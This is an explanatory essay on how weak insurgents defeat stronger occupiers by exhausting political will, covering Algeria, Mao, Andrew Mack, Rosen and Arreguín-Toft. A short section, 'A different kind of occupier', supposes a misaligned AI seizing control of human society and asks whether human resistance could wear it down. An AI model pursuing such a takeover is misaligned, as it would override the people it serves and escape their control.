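# Insurgent victory through exhausting an occupier's political will, and whether it could work against an AI

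## What does it mean to win by exhausting an occupier's will?

Algeria won its independence from France in the Algerian war (1954–62). France, which treated Algeria in law as a set of French departments, fought the National Liberation Front (FLN), a nationalist movement that almost nobody had heard of before its first attacks on 1 November 1954. The FLN's fighters were insurgents, meaning members of an armed group that fights the power governing its territory and has no state of its own. France was far stronger and its army won most of the fighting, yet France conceded independence. Political scientists call a war in which one side has far greater material power an asymmetric conflict. Algeria is a standard example of how the weaker side can win one, by making the war such a burden, for so long, that the stronger side gives up a fight it still has the means to continue.

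France had 50,000 troops in Algeria in November 1954, fewer than 15,000 of them fit for operations, according to Frédéric Médard's *The military aspects of the Algerian War*. By August 1956 there were 460,000. *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*, by the political scientist Andrew Mack (1975), gives a round figure of 400,000 for the peak. To expand the force, the government recalled nearly 100,000 former conscripts and extended military service to almost 28 months. The FLN fought this army with guerrilla warfare, in which small groups raid, ambush and plant bombs, then hide in the hills or among the population, and seldom try to hold ground.

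In the autumn of 1956 the bombings spread to Algiers, the capital. On 7 January 1957 the government gave the army police powers there, and by September General Massu's paratroopers had won the Battle of Algiers by dismantling the FLN's network in the city. They used torture widely, and more than 2,000 suspects disappeared. In Mack's judgement the FLN never regained the military initiative, but the torture did much to provoke opposition in France to the war.

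France's military position kept improving. France built electrified and mined fences along the borders with Tunisia and Morocco. FLN fighters tried to cross them in large numbers in early 1958 and lost 4,000 men, against 1,000 French dead. From February 1959, General Challe swept the country from west to east with mobile reserves. By March 1960, according to Médard's figures, Challe's troops had killed 33,800 insurgents and captured 14,100, leaving around 22,000. In *De Gaulle and Algeria*, the historian Maurice Vaïsse describes the FLN's army under this offensive as "on its knees".

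It still had a sanctuary, a place where insurgents can rest and resupply out of the occupier's reach. About 30,000 of its men were in Tunisia and Morocco, where France could not attack them without diplomatic repercussions. When French aircraft bombed the Tunisian village of Sakiet Sidi Youssef in February 1958 and killed 72 people, Tunisia took the case to the United Nations. Médard writes that by the end these men had long given up on freeing Algeria by force and were waiting for "a diplomatic victory". They got one when France signed a ceasefire agreement at Évian in March 1962. French voters approved it the next month with 90.7% of the votes cast, and Algeria became independent in July.

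### How an army can win and its country lose

A state's capacity to fight consists of its soldiers, weapons and money. Its political will is the readiness of its government, and of those the government depends on, to keep committing them to the war. A state is defeated militarily when its enemy destroys that capacity, and politically when it abandons what it was fighting for, even if its army is intact or winning.

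France's defeat was political. Médard counts 25,000 dead in the French army, including 8,000 from accident or illness, and about 153,000 dead on the FLN's side, including 10,000 whom the movement killed in its own purges. The FLN's side lost roughly six times as many people as the French army. The operations cost France 54 billion new francs, about €75 billion in 2022 money. That was expensive, but France had not run out of men or money. In all the wars of this kind that Mack examined, the stronger side mobilised only a fraction of its potential strength.

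An occupier here means the stronger side, which holds or tries to hold the insurgents' territory. (Many French people in 1954 would have rejected the word, since they saw Algeria as part of France.) The metropole is the occupier's home country. The FLN had no means of invading France's, so for France this was a limited war, one in which a side's survival is not at stake and the war has to compete with its other goals. That is why France did not mobilise more. For the FLN it was a total war, because its survival was at stake and the war came before everything else. Mack built a theory on that difference. In French law, the conflict was a "law-enforcement operation" until 1999, when France recognised it as a war.

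Polls by the institute Ifop track the change in French public opinion on Algeria fairly closely. In October 1955, according to Ifop's *De 1955 à 1959, l’évolution de l’opinion sur la situation en Algérie* (2014), 47% wanted Algeria to remain French departments and 26% would accept a looser tie. By September 1957, as the Battle of Algiers ended in French victory, the figures were 36% and 40%. In January 1958, for the first time, more people thought the situation had improved over the previous six months (29%) than thought it had worsened (11%). Yet 56% wanted the government to seek ceasefire talks with the rebellion's leaders. In February 1959, the month Challe's offensive began, 51% agreed that France would sooner or later have to grant independence, up from 41% the previous August.

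So good news from the front did not make people want to continue the war. They had not come to support the FLN either. That same month, 52% favoured negotiating with the FLN, even though 43% believed that most Algerian Muslims disapproved of the rebels and only 20% believed that most approved.

"Exhaustion" is a slightly misleading word here, because France never had some of the will it is supposed to have lost. In April 1956, less than eighteen months into the war, 48% of French respondents already said they would not accept higher taxes to pay for it, and the same share opposed sending most of the young men then doing their military service. Opinion also moved in both directions. Support for talks fell from 53% in July 1956 to 45% in September 1957 before it recovered.

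Public opinion can end a war only if somebody in office acts on it, and for years no French government could. Three governments fell between May 1957 and April 1958, according to the Musée de l'Armée, France's army museum. In May 1958 Pierre Pflimlin, the incoming prime minister, mentioned the possibility of negotiating with the FLN. French settlers in Algiers responded with a mass demonstration and, with the help of some soldiers, set up their own committees. The crisis returned General Charles de Gaulle to power and ended the Fourth Republic, France's post-war constitution. In all, the war brought down six prime ministers and one republic, according to *Histoire de la guerre d'Algérie*, a French history of the conflict.

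De Gaulle first fought harder and later negotiated. In Vaïsse's account, he grew increasingly impatient as the talks dragged on, wanted to return France to the forefront of Europe through an alliance with Germany, and eventually accepted terms that look excessive in hindsight. The war was a limited one for de Gaulle because he had other priorities.

Exhausting an occupier's will means exhausting the will of whoever can call off the war, even if some of the army wants to continue. In April 1961, a group of French generals in Algiers rebelled against their own government. The CIA's *Central Intelligence Bulletin* that month linked the revolt to a widespread belief that a negotiated independence was close. These officers thought, with some reason, that they were winning, and they were ready to keep fighting. Their resolve made no difference because the decision to end the war belonged to the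 government.

Historians disagree about how much of this was the FLN's doing. Durez, a scholar of international relations, emphasises foreign pressure, arguing that de Gaulle first tried to change the balance of power at home and abroad, then adapted to foreign demands when that failed. Vaïsse reports that American influence was undeniable under the Fourth Republic but is harder to establish under de Gaulle. Médard cites both foreign pressure and a public tired of the war. Foreign pressure also acts on a government's will rather than its army, so the defeat was political on any of these accounts. But Algeria is poor evidence that an insurgent with no friendly neighbours and no audience abroad can exhaust an occupier's will by inflicting losses alone.

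### Protracted war

The best-known statement of the method, Mao Zedong's *On Protracted War* (1938), predates the Algerian war. In this series of lectures, given during Japan's invasion of China, Mao disagreed both with Chinese who thought their country was doomed and with those who thought it could win quickly. He argued instead for a long war, and his reasoning can be summarized in four steps.

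1. Refuse battle on the enemy's terms. Fight when victory is certain, avoid fighting when it is not, and never stake the whole war on one engagement. If that means giving up territory, give it up and gain time.
2. Survive. An army that still exists can take land back later. One that has died defending the land cannot.
3. Impose costs steadily. Guerrillas behind the lines force the invader to guard every road and convoy, which strains the invader's economy and wears down the morale of the troops.
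4. Wait for the balance to shift, as one's own side organises, foreign help arrives and trouble grows in the enemy's country.

The FLN's losses at the border fences in 1958 show what neglecting the first step can cost.

Mao's waiting was less passive than the list suggests. The lectures divide the war into three stages: the enemy advances, then there is a long stalemate fought mainly by guerrillas, and then China counter-attacks with regular armies and drives the Japanese back to the Yalu River, on the Korean border. Mao did not expect Japan's rulers to lose heart. He said that anyone who hoped moderates in Tokyo would stop the war was "harbouring illusions", because the ruling class would keep fighting until it fell. He also warned that the method would not work in a small country, which has too little room to retreat and gain time. So the original theory of protracted war is only partly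 about will, because it also relies on the weak side eventually becoming strong enough to win battles.

The FLN never reached that last stage. It survived, forced France to keep spending money and losing lives, and won when France lost the political will to continue. The slogan for this shorter version comes from *The Vietnam Negotiations* (1969), an article about the American war in Vietnam by Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor about to become President Nixon's national security adviser. Kissinger called it a cardinal maxim that "the guerrilla wins if he does not lose", whereas a conventional army loses if it does not win.

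The reason is that the government has to do far more than the guerrillas. It must be able to protect nearly all villagers, well over 90% by Kissinger's guess, before they will risk siding with it. The guerrillas only have to show occasionally that they can punish people who co-operate, and one assassination may shake confidence for months. If the government's side includes a foreign army that plans to go home, that army's victories matter only if what it leaves behind can survive without it, while the insurgents only need to be there in sufficient strength after it leaves. Kissinger added that counting bodies does not help to judge who is ahead, because people far from home will accept fewer losses than people fighting on their own soil.

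The maxim that a guerrilla wins by not losing holds only against an opponent who will eventually stop fighting. If the opponent can fight indefinitely and does not mind doing so, a guerrilla who avoids defeat only prolongs the war.

### A different kind of occupier

A misaligned AI pursues goals that its makers and users did not intend and would reject. In an AI takeover, AI systems seize control of human society against human wishes. The people who resisted a takeover would be in roughly the FLN's position, facing an opponent with far greater material power whose forces they could not hope to destroy. This raises the question of whether they could win as the FLN did.

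The war in Algeria put pressure on the French government through taxpayers, conscripts who might be killed, and voters who could be asked in a referendum whether they wanted it to end. An AI occupier might have no public, hold no elections and send machines instead of conscripts. It is unclear what, if anything, a human resistance could then wear down.

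## Why did Andrew Mack think powerful states lose small wars?

Mack wanted to know why industrial states had conquered much of the world with small forces in the nineteenth century, but some of them failed against the same peoples after 1945 with huge forces. France ruled Indochina, now Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia, for more than sixty years with a locally based army of about 15,000. Between 1946 and 1954 it sent nearly 200,000 troops against the Vietminh, a communist-led independence movement, and lost. The United States later sent about 500,000 to Vietnam and also had to withdraw.

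Mao had already explained how insurgents survive. Mack took their survival as given and asked why an undefeated occupier would withdraw. That was a sensible way to divide the problem, but a critic later found a gap in it.

### From a limited war to a divided country

Mack's argument starts from the fact that insurgents cannot invade the occupier's home country. Even if they destroy every unit the occupier has sent, it can raise and send more troops. At Dien Bien Phu in 1954, the Vietminh wiped out a French garrison, but by Mack's figures only 3% of the French forces in Indochina took part in the battle, and the United States was paying for most of the war. France had the means to continue, but after the defeat its government no longer had the political support to send more men.

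As in Algeria, the war is therefore total for the insurgents and limited for the occupier. Mack thought this would unite the insurgents' society and divide the occupier's. Foreign troops give rival groups a common enemy, which is why so many of these movements called themselves national liberation fronts. Mack suggested that in some places the occupier's repression itself created the consensus against it. Malaya was an exception, because a deep ethnic divide separated the Chinese insurgents from the Malays. Unity also depends on people believing that resistance can work. Most people in Nazi-occupied Europe preferred surrender until Germany began to lose.

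The occupier has nothing comparable to unite it. During the Second World War Britain suspended elections and formed a coalition government, and Mack thought a "guns or butter" debate was inconceivable in that kind of war. In a limited war the debate is unavoidable, because ministries, parties and interest groups all have other uses for the money and the men. The occupier also expects to win easily, so it sees no need to mobilise fully. At the peak of the ground war in Vietnam, American troops there made up roughly 0.25% of the US population.

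Mack used the term "direct costs" for the soldiers an occupier loses and the equipment insurgents destroy. A small country cannot hope to inflict enough of these losses to disarm a major industrial power, and Mack thought it would be "lunatic" to try. Direct costs matter only when they lead to indirect costs, which are psychological and political: quarrels at home, distrust of the government, and soldiers who no longer see why they should risk their lives.

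The conversion happens mostly through escalation. More fighting takes more troops, which may mean a draft, higher taxes and inflation. People accept such burdens when their country is in danger. When it is not, civilians and soldiers start asking what the burdens are for. In the last years of the Vietnam War, the American army had mutinies, widespread drug addiction and murders of officers who ordered dangerous patrols. Some senior officers wanted to withdraw before morale collapsed completely.

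Moral objections grow for the same reason. Mack contrasted American protests over napalm and defoliants in Vietnam with the lack of outrage in Britain over the bombing of Dresden and other German cities. He slightly overdrew the contrast, since a few British politicians and churchmen did object. He attributed the difference to the stakes rather than to British callousness, since people are less inclined to question a method of fighting when they think their survival depends on the result. An occupier in a small war therefore faces more opposition at home for the same cruelty, as France did over torture in Algiers.

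Eventually the argument about the war becomes a problem in itself. "Time is a resource in politics," Mack wrote, and a government that has to keep defending a war has less time for everything else it wants to do. On Mack's account, the war's opponents gain ground until the leaders have no choice but to concede, though plenty of people may support the war to the end. Two more common explanations are that the whole nation gradually tires of the war or that its leaders come to see that it is wrong. De Gaulle fits Mack's account only partly. The Algerian war did get in the way of his plans for Europe, but he still had some choice if he accepted poor terms out of impatience.

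Mack believed the balance would "inevitably" shift towards those who wanted to withdraw, provided the insurgents could keep imposing costs. He made a forecast that tests this. In 1974 the Irish Republican Army (IRA) was fighting to end British rule in Northern Ireland, and campaigns to withdraw the troops were gaining support in England. Portugal was fighting insurgents in its African colonies. Mack concluded that Britain and Portugal would both withdraw, and that only when and how remained undecided. Portugal did withdraw. Britain continued its military operation until 2007, and Northern Ireland is still part of the United Kingdom, although the IRA went on imposing costs for another two decades. Perhaps those costs were too low, but Mack never specified how high they had to be.

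### The occupier's dilemma

An occupier has to control territory as well as win battles. If it spreads its troops out to hold the country, each post is weak enough for the guerrillas to attack, but if it gathers them into strong units, it leaves most of the country unguarded. Mack took this idea from Mao and from Vo Nguyen Giap, the North Vietnamese commander.

Suppose an occupier has 100,000 soldiers and 1,000 villages to hold. If it puts 100 soldiers in each, a band of 300 guerrillas can overrun any village. Garrisons of 500 would keep the guerrillas away, but the occupier could then protect only 200 villages and would have to abandon the other 800. It would need 500,000 soldiers to put 500 in every village.

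The military solution is to send many more troops, as France did in Algeria. But reinforcements increase the war's burden at home, where the occupier is politically weakest. If the government brings some of them back to calm the opposition, the remaining troops are spread more thinly and the military problem gets worse. Mack therefore thought insurgents should try to provoke the occupier into escalating, even though escalation brings more soldiers to fight them.

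Governments often accuse anti-war movements of helping the enemy. Mack thought the accusation was correct in a narrow sense, whatever the protesters intend, because their opposition limits how many troops an occupier can send. He also thought these movements underestimated their influence. They see the war continue after each protest and conclude that they have failed, even though they are adding to political pressure that builds over years.

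### Why Mack did not blame democracy

Mack's explanation might apply only to democracies, where people can protest and vote. The record available to him seemed to support that reading. Democracies had given way in Indochina, Algeria, Cyprus, Aden, Palestine and Indonesia, while the Soviet Union had crushed resistance in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. The French strategist Roger Trinquier even argued that a country would have to change its entire social structure to keep defeatists at home from betraying its troops.

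Mack accepted that secrecy helps an occupier. American bombing created more civilian refugees in Laos than in Vietnam, yet the bombing of Laos caused far less controversy because the authorities kept the press out of the battle zones. But he thought the underlying cause was the structure of the conflict, meaning who threatens whose survival. Under any political system people compete over resources, and a limited war is one of the things they compete over. In a closed regime the competition takes place mainly within the ruling elite. In Portugal's dictatorship, for example, part of the elite wanted to give up the African wars for closer ties with Western Europe.

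Mack thought Hungary and Czechoslovakia did not count against his claim about closed regimes, because Soviet forces ended the resistance before losses could build up. That is reasonable, but excluding the two clearest counterexamples leaves the claim resting mostly on Portugal.

If Mack is right, insurgents can exhaust an occupier only if some people in the occupying country want its resources for something else and have enough power to get them. These people need not be voters. The country's rulers must also be able to survive a defeat, so Mack excluded settler regimes such as white-ruled Rhodesia, whose rulers were fighting for their own survival.

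### How much each side will suffer

Three years before Mack's article, Rosen (1972), in *War power and the willingness to suffer*, had analyzed the problem in terms of power and cost tolerance, which is the amount of loss a side will accept before it gives up. A weak side can win if its advantage in cost tolerance is larger than its disadvantage in power.

Rosen quoted a prediction by Ho Chi Minh, the North Vietnamese leader, that the Americans would kill ten Vietnamese for every soldier they lost and would still tire first. At that rate, the Vietnamese side had to be willing to bear more than ten times as many deaths as the Americans, and it was. In *The Search for the "Breaking Point" in Vietnam* (1980), the political scientist John Mueller estimated the communist side's battle deaths at 500,000 to 600,000, against about 46,500 Americans. The South Vietnamese army, which did much of the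 fighting, lost about 220,000 more. The communist losses came to between 2.5% and 3% of the population Mueller counted as theirs. Of the hundreds of participants in 100 international wars since 1816, scarcely any had lost even 2%.

High cost tolerance is usually not enough, though. Mueller reports that Rosen studied 40 international wars and found that a side with more power but less cost tolerance still had the better odds of winning, about 60 to 40. American leaders who expected North Vietnam to break were wrong, but past wars gave them some reason to expect it.

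Rosen's approach also exposes a weakness in Mack's. Mack thought insurgents were willing to suffer because they were under occupation, which made the war total for them. North Vietnam does not fully fit this explanation. The United States aimed to keep the North out of the South, not to overthrow its government, so the North's leaders could have stopped fighting and kept their state. They did fear an American invasion in the early years, and the insurgents in the South faced foreign troops every day. Even so, Mueller found it puzzling that the North would suffer so much for something not central to its survival.

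In a reply printed with Mueller's article, the political scientist Richard Betts argued that the North regarded the South as part of itself, not as a separate country to acquire, which made unification close to an absolute goal. In Betts's summary, Hanoi was willing to fight endlessly to avoid defeat, while the American public would rather lose than keep fighting. This supports Mack's belief that unequal stakes decided the war. But the stakes Betts describes came from what the Vietnamese believed about their country, and nobody could have inferred them from one side's ability to invade the other.

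### Three objections to Mack

In *How the Weak Win Wars*, the political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft (2001) called Mack's the only strong general explanation of asymmetric conflicts so far, but raised three objections to it.

**Strong states often treat small wars as vital.** Before the South African War of 1899–1902, British leaders reasoned that their empire depended on India, India on the sea route round the Cape of Good Hope, and the route on Cape Colony. They therefore saw two small inland Boer republics as a danger to the whole empire. American leaders similarly convinced themselves that losing South Vietnam would destroy their credibility as leaders of the free world. According to Arreguín-Toft, they limited the war because they feared that China would intervene and start a third world war, not because they cared little about the outcome. A state may also become more determined once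 it starts fighting, as the Soviet Union did in Afghanistan.

Arreguín-Toft takes Mack to mean that the more powerful a state is relative to its enemy, the less it cares about winning. Mack's article doesn't make that claim, and it has a decent reply to the objection. Mack expected pro-war governments to cite vital interests and national prestige, and thought it made no difference whether they were right. He thought it mattered what the war's opponents believed was at stake and how much political influence they had. A president can sincerely believe Vietnam is vital and still fail to persuade the people who bear the burden of the war. Mack cited the South African War as a case in which long and bitter resistance produced opposition in Britain.

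Britain won that war, however. Mack also conceded that a strong state will resist withdrawal more when it has important interests at stake, even if its survival is safe, and thought this had been true of the Soviet Union in Eastern Europe. This concession weakens his argument. If interests can vary so much among states that no insurgent could invade, then we can't infer how determined an occupier will be from the insurgents' inability to invade it. Anyone predicting the outcome has to assess the occupier's determination separately, which is closer to Rosen's method than to Mack's.

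**Some asymmetric conflicts end quickly.** Political division takes time to develop, and unequal stakes do not explain why one occupier wins in a few months while another is still fighting ten years later. Mack argued that insurgents prolong a war by avoiding open battle. Arreguín-Toft replied that weak sides do not always fight as guerrillas, and that some who do lose quickly anyway.

Arreguín-Toft is right about this, although Mack had deliberately set the question aside. Mack claimed only that if the insurgents survive and keep inflicting losses, the occupier will divide, which gives insurgents little help in judging whether they will survive.

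The occupier's aims also affect how long a war lasts. According to *Patricia L. Sullivan*, the Scholars Strategy Network's profile of a political scientist who studies military interventions, when major powers intervene for something they can take by brute force, the intervention lasts 15 months on average and 75% succeed. When they need the target country to comply, it lasts 36 months on average and fewer than half succeed. These figures cover many kinds of intervention, not only wars against insurgents. But an occupier that needs people's co-operation gives them something to withhold, and Mack's distinction between total and limited war does not capture that.

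**The most serious objection is that weak sides have been winning more often.** Arreguín-Toft looked at wars from 1800 to 1998 in which one side had at least five times the other's material power. The weaker side won nearly 30% of them, and its share rose over time. The stronger side lost only four of the 32 listed wars that began before 1850. If a large gap in power makes strong states lose, similar gaps should have produced similar results in 1830 and 1960.

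Mack's article opens with this change. In the colonial wars, Mack argued, local armies mostly met European troops in open battle and lost so fast that opposition had no time to form in Europe, where quick victories were popular. Mack cited the strategist Edward Katzenbach, who thought European armies had looked so effective largely because their opponents were willing to die bravely, in huge numbers and for nothing. Later insurgents refused to fight that way.

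International conditions had changed too. When the Netherlands fought Indonesian nationalists in the late 1940s, the United States threatened to cut off Dutch post-war reconstruction aid unless the Netherlands reached a settlement. Britain faced little such pressure during its war against the Mau Mau rebellion in Kenya. Mack thought he couldn't generalize about foreign pressure because it depends on the period. He may be right, but his theory then leaves out one plausible cause of the trend.

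Mack would also have distrusted the statistics. There were too few wars of the right kind for significance tests, and he warned that enlarging the sample by mixing different kinds of war across a century may hide the relationship researchers are looking for. Arreguín-Toft's list mixes them, since it includes the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, which two states fought with regular armies.

Mack's small sample limits what he could conclude, however. He found that the war had deeply divided the occupier's country in every case where the insurgents won, but showing that division causes defeat also requires knowing how divided occupiers were in the wars they won. The historian Larisa Deriglazova later tested the theory on two databases of conflicts, along with Britain's colonial wars and the American war in Iraq. Reviewing her 2014 book, *Great Powers, Small Wars*, in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*,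 US Air Force major Ian Bertram judged that the data supported the theory but that the British and Iraqi cases were too different to compare well.

Mack called the article "pre-theoretical" and said that a single model could hardly account for every asymmetric conflict. He wanted to give researchers the right questions and did not promise automatic answers. This caution is hard to reconcile with his conclusion, which warns governments that costs will "inevitably" produce widespread opposition at home, and the cautious version is better supported. Arreguín-Toft accepts that domestic pressure drove the United States out of Vietnam, and that such pressure grows when a war lasts longer than people expected, but disagrees with Mack about what makes the war last. Mack himself attributed the change since colonial times to the weak learning to fight differently, and Arreguín-Toft made that the centre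 of a rival theory.

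## Does strategy decide who outlasts whom?

Arreguín-Toft argues that how long a war lasts, the question Mack set aside, depends on how the two sides' strategies interact. He set out this strategic interaction thesis in his 2001 article and developed it in a 2005 book with the same title.

He illustrates the idea with a boxing match. In 1974 George Foreman, the hardest hitter of his generation, spent several rounds punching Muhammad Ali, who leaned back and let the ropes absorb much of the force. Foreman was worn out by the fifth round, and Ali knocked him out in the eighth. Both men badly wanted to win, so unequal motivation, the core of Mack's theory, can't account for the result. (A boxer can't decide halfway through that he has better things to do, though, and France more or less did.)

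### Direct and indirect approaches

Arreguín-Toft defines strategy as a side's plan for using its armed forces to achieve its goals. He sorts strategies into direct approaches, which aim to destroy the enemy's armed forces and so its capacity to fight, and indirect approaches, which aim to destroy the enemy's will to fight.

He also assumes that the strong side attacks and the weak side defends. The strong side can then choose between a direct attack and barbarism, his term for systematically violating the laws of war, especially by attacking civilians. The weak side can choose between a direct defence, which means meeting the attacker's army with its own, and guerrilla warfare, so there are four possible pairings of strategies.

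| | Weak side defends directly | Weak side fights as guerrillas |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong side attacks directly** | Same approach: strong side should win quickly | Opposite approaches: weak side should win a long war |
| **Strong side uses barbarism** | Opposite approaches: weak side should win a long war | Same approach: strong side should win quickly |

In the first and simplest pairing, two regular armies fight over the same things and largely agree on what it means to lose a major battle or a capital city. The stronger side can use its full advantage, so it wins.

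Guerrillas facing a direct attack avoid open battle and, as Mao advised, give up territory to gain time. The attacker's soldiers struggle to tell fighters from civilians and kill many civilians by mistake, which strengthens resistance. The war can go on for as long as the guerrillas have a sanctuary and a population willing to provide food, information and recruits.

Barbarism against a direct defence usually means a blockade, a siege or the bombing of cities. These methods are slow and often strengthen the resolve they are meant to break, as German bombing did in London.

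Barbarism affects guerrillas differently because they depend so heavily on civilians. They can't protect their families while away fighting, so they rely on some restraint by the enemy. The Boer commanders who voted narrowly to fight on as guerrillas in 1900 wrongly counted on British civility. An attacker willing to kill or imprison the population can cut guerrillas off from the people who sustain them.

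This last pairing fits the scheme awkwardly. Arreguín-Toft classes barbarism as an indirect approach, yet says it beats guerrillas by destroying their capacity to fight, which is what a direct approach is supposed to do. The rule that matching approaches favour the strong therefore combines two independent claims: that big armies beat small armies, and that guerrillas lose when they lose their civilian support.

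Arreguín-Toft uses expectations to explain why long wars should favour the weak. The greater a state's advantage, the faster its leaders and public expect to win. If a war against a tiny opponent drags on, the leaders can escalate, which makes the war more expensive, or carry on as before and look incompetent. Either choice creates pressure at home to end the war. Leaders may also resort to barbarism to save their own soldiers' lives, but this risks scandal at home and intervention from abroad.

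A 2008 article by Sullivan, summarised by the Scholars Strategy Network, offers some independent support for this. Sullivan found that uncertainty about what it will take to achieve a war's aims puts strong states at greater risk of long, expensive and unsuccessful interventions.

### How much stronger is the strong side?

To test the theory, Arreguín-Toft needed a measure of power that worked for both 1820 and 1990. He multiplied each side's population by the size of its armed forces, then halved the strong side's product because strong states usually have commitments elsewhere. A war counts as asymmetric if the strong side's halved figure is at least five times the weak side's.

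In 1965 the United States had about 194 million people and 2.5 million troops. North Vietnam had about 19 million people and 256,000 troops. The calculation is:

(194 million × 2.5 million ÷ 2) ÷ (19 million × 256,000) ≈ 50

The United States was thus about 50 times as powerful as North Vietnam. Arreguín-Toft's own figure is 49 to 1, presumably from less rounded numbers, or 53 to 1 with the allies that sent combat troops. The measure covers everything a state could have used in the war, including what it didn't send.

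Multiplying population by troops makes gaps between the two sides look larger. The United States had roughly ten times North Vietnam's population and ten times its troops, which gives a ratio of 100 to 1 before halving. A state with only 3.2 times its enemy's population and 3.2 times its troops passes the five-to-one threshold after halving. That is a big advantage, but many people would not call the smaller side hopeless.

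The measure also leaves out wealth and the quality of weapons. In the book, Arreguín-Toft calls gross national product perhaps the most useful single measure, but no such figures exist for the years before the 1920s. Leaving out wealth has some odd results. His list records the Second Opium War (1856–60) and the Sino-Japanese War of 1894–95 as failures by the strong side. That side must be China, which lost the first war to Britain and France and the second to Japan. Israel must likewise be the weak side in the Six-Day War of 1967, which it won in less than a week with tanks and aircraft.

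His figures are an imperfect guide to an insurgency's chances, because some of the "weak" winners had better armies than their opponents and won on the battlefield without having to outlast them.

### What happened in the wars since 1800

Arreguín-Toft took most of his cases from the Correlates of War project, a widely used database of wars. He listed 197 asymmetric wars between 1800 and 1998 and had enough information to classify the strategies in about 170 of them.

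The results fit the theory. The strong side won 76% of the same-approach wars, while the weak side won 63% of the opposite-approach wars. If strategy and outcome were unrelated, a difference this large would arise less than once in a thousand times. The difference was larger still in the separate phases of wars in which the sides changed strategy, where the weak side came out ahead in 78% of opposite-approach phases and 23% of same-approach ones. Opposite-approach wars also lasted longer, averaging 4.86 years compared with 2.69 years for same-approach wars.

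Outside help alone does not explain the pattern. Even without foreign support, the weak side was three times as likely to win when it took the opposite approach to its opponent's as when it took the same one.

But there were only 22 opposite-approach wars, and the strong side failed to win 14 of them. If historians reclassified three of those 14 as victories for the strong side, the weak side's success rate would fall from 63% to 50%. That is still about twice its rate in same-approach wars, so the change wouldn't refute the theory, but it does mean the 63% is a rough figure.

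The article also combines the results for the two kinds of same-approach war. It counts guerrillas crushed through barbarism together with small armies beaten in open battle, so the figures do not show how often guerrilla warfare works. An insurgent can't take 63% as the odds of success, because that figure applies only if the occupier chooses the wrong response.

### Why the weak started winning more often

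Arreguín-Toft's 2005 book gives the strong side's record by half-century. The table shows this record next to the share of opposite-approach wars from the 2001 article, whose last period ends in 1998.

| Period | Strong side won | Weak side won | Wars with opposite approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–49 | 88.2% | 11.8% | 5.9% |
| 1850–99 | 79.5% | 20.5% | 10.1% |
| 1900–49 | 65.1% | 34.9% | 16.1% |
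| 1950–99 | 48.8% | 51.2% | 22.2% |

The trend is the same in ten-year and five-year periods.

Arreguín-Toft explains the trend through imitation. After the Second World War, the United States, its European allies and the Soviet Union modelled their armies on the blitzkrieg, in which fast armoured forces break through and paralyse the enemy's army. Weak movements, including the Vietminh and the Algerian rebels, copied Mao's guerrilla warfare instead. Direct attacks therefore met guerrilla defences more often, and strong states lost more often.

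Both columns on the right do rise together. But a rough calculation, which is not Arreguín-Toft's, suggests that strategy explains only a small part of the trend. Suppose the weak side's chances depended on nothing except the pairing of strategies, so that it always won 24% of same-approach wars and 63% of opposite-approach wars. In 1800–49, when 5.9% of wars were opposite-approach, it should have won:

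0.941 × 24% + 0.059 × 63% ≈ 26%

In the last period, when 22.2% were opposite-approach, it should have won:

0.778 × 24% + 0.222 × 63% ≈ 33%

The actual figure rose by about 39 percentage points, from 11.8% to 51.2%. The change in strategies accounts for about six of those points.

Missing data could hide some of the effect. The list gives no strategies for the wars in Tunisia, Morocco, Cameroon and Angola, all of which the strong side lost after 1950. Counting all four as opposite-approach wars would raise the expected figure for the last period, but only to about 36%.

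Adrien Schu, then a doctoral student attached to the French defence ministry's research institute, reached a similar conclusion in *Fiche de lecture « How the Weak Win Wars »*, the ministry's critical note on the book. Schu looked only at same-approach wars, where the theory expects the strong to win. The weak side won 7% of them in 1800–49 and 32% in 1950–2003, so something other than a difference in strategy was helping weak sides.

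Schu also asked why only the weak should learn from other people's wars. Arreguín-Toft has a fairly good answer. An army can't quickly change its equipment and training, and the superpowers had good reason to prepare for a war against each other in Europe, even if that left them badly prepared for guerrillas. This explains why strong states were slow to adapt, but not why they also began to lose more of the wars that suited them.

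The book discusses other possible explanations, including the spread of modern small arms, the rise of nationalism, superpower support for the weak side during the Cold War, and the decline in the number of authoritarian great powers. Mack would have added pressure from foreign governments.

The best-known later statistical study is *Rage Against the Machines* (2009), by the political scientist Jason Lyall and the US Army officer Isaiah Wilson. They examined 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005 and found that states with more mechanised armies were more likely to lose. Nineteenth-century armies lived largely off the country they marched through, so their soldiers dealt with local people constantly and learned who was who. Soldiers who travel in armoured vehicles and receive supplies from a distant base learn much less, so they find it harder to tell insurgents from everyone else and may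 create new enemies by punishing the wrong people. Lyall and Wilson also found that states lost more often when the insurgents had outside support and when the state was a foreign occupier.

This partly supports Arreguín-Toft, who also thought that armies built for tank battles were bad at fighting guerrillas. But his book's publisher describes his results as independent of weapons technology, and Lyall and Wilson give a reason to doubt that. If mechanisation makes an army both more likely to attack directly and worse at gathering information, some of the effect he attributes to strategy may come from equipment.

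### Do good prospects come before the strategy?

The weak side also chooses its strategy partly based on what it expects to happen, so a strategy may be correlated with victory without causing it.

Arreguín-Toft acknowledges that guerrilla warfare needs a sanctuary and a supportive population. Both would help a weak side however it fought. A movement without them may have to choose between surrender and a hopeless battle, and if it fights, it counts in the data as a failed direct defence. Guerrillas could therefore have a better record than small regular armies only because movements with good prospects become guerrillas.

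Arreguín-Toft replies that circumstances limit the choice of strategy but don't determine it. In 1870, after Prussia and its allies had destroyed one of the main French armies at Sedan, France had the terrain and popular support for a guerrilla war and seriously considered fighting one. It surrendered because it did not want to lose Paris. Strong states often go to war with an army they built for a different enemy, so they are not choosing the strategy most likely to work.

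The French example shows that a weak side can have good conditions for guerrilla warfare, such as friends and hiding places, and choose not to use them. It does not show that guerrillas would do well without those conditions. Arreguín-Toft accepted that even perfect data would establish only a correlation, so he relied on case studies, most importantly Vietnam, to show that strategy was the cause.

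### Fitting a whole war into one category

Sides often change strategy during a war or use several at once, as happened in 39 of the wars that Arreguín-Toft classified. He classified these wars by the last pairing of strategies if they came in sequence, and by the pairing he judged most important if they overlapped.

He argued that this made the test harder for his theory to pass. A strong state has more resources to recover from a bad strategy, so looking only at the whole war hides many of its early failures. That is plausible, but the last strategy in a war is partly a result of how the war has gone, and choosing the decisive pairing relies heavily on the judgment of a historian who already knows who won.

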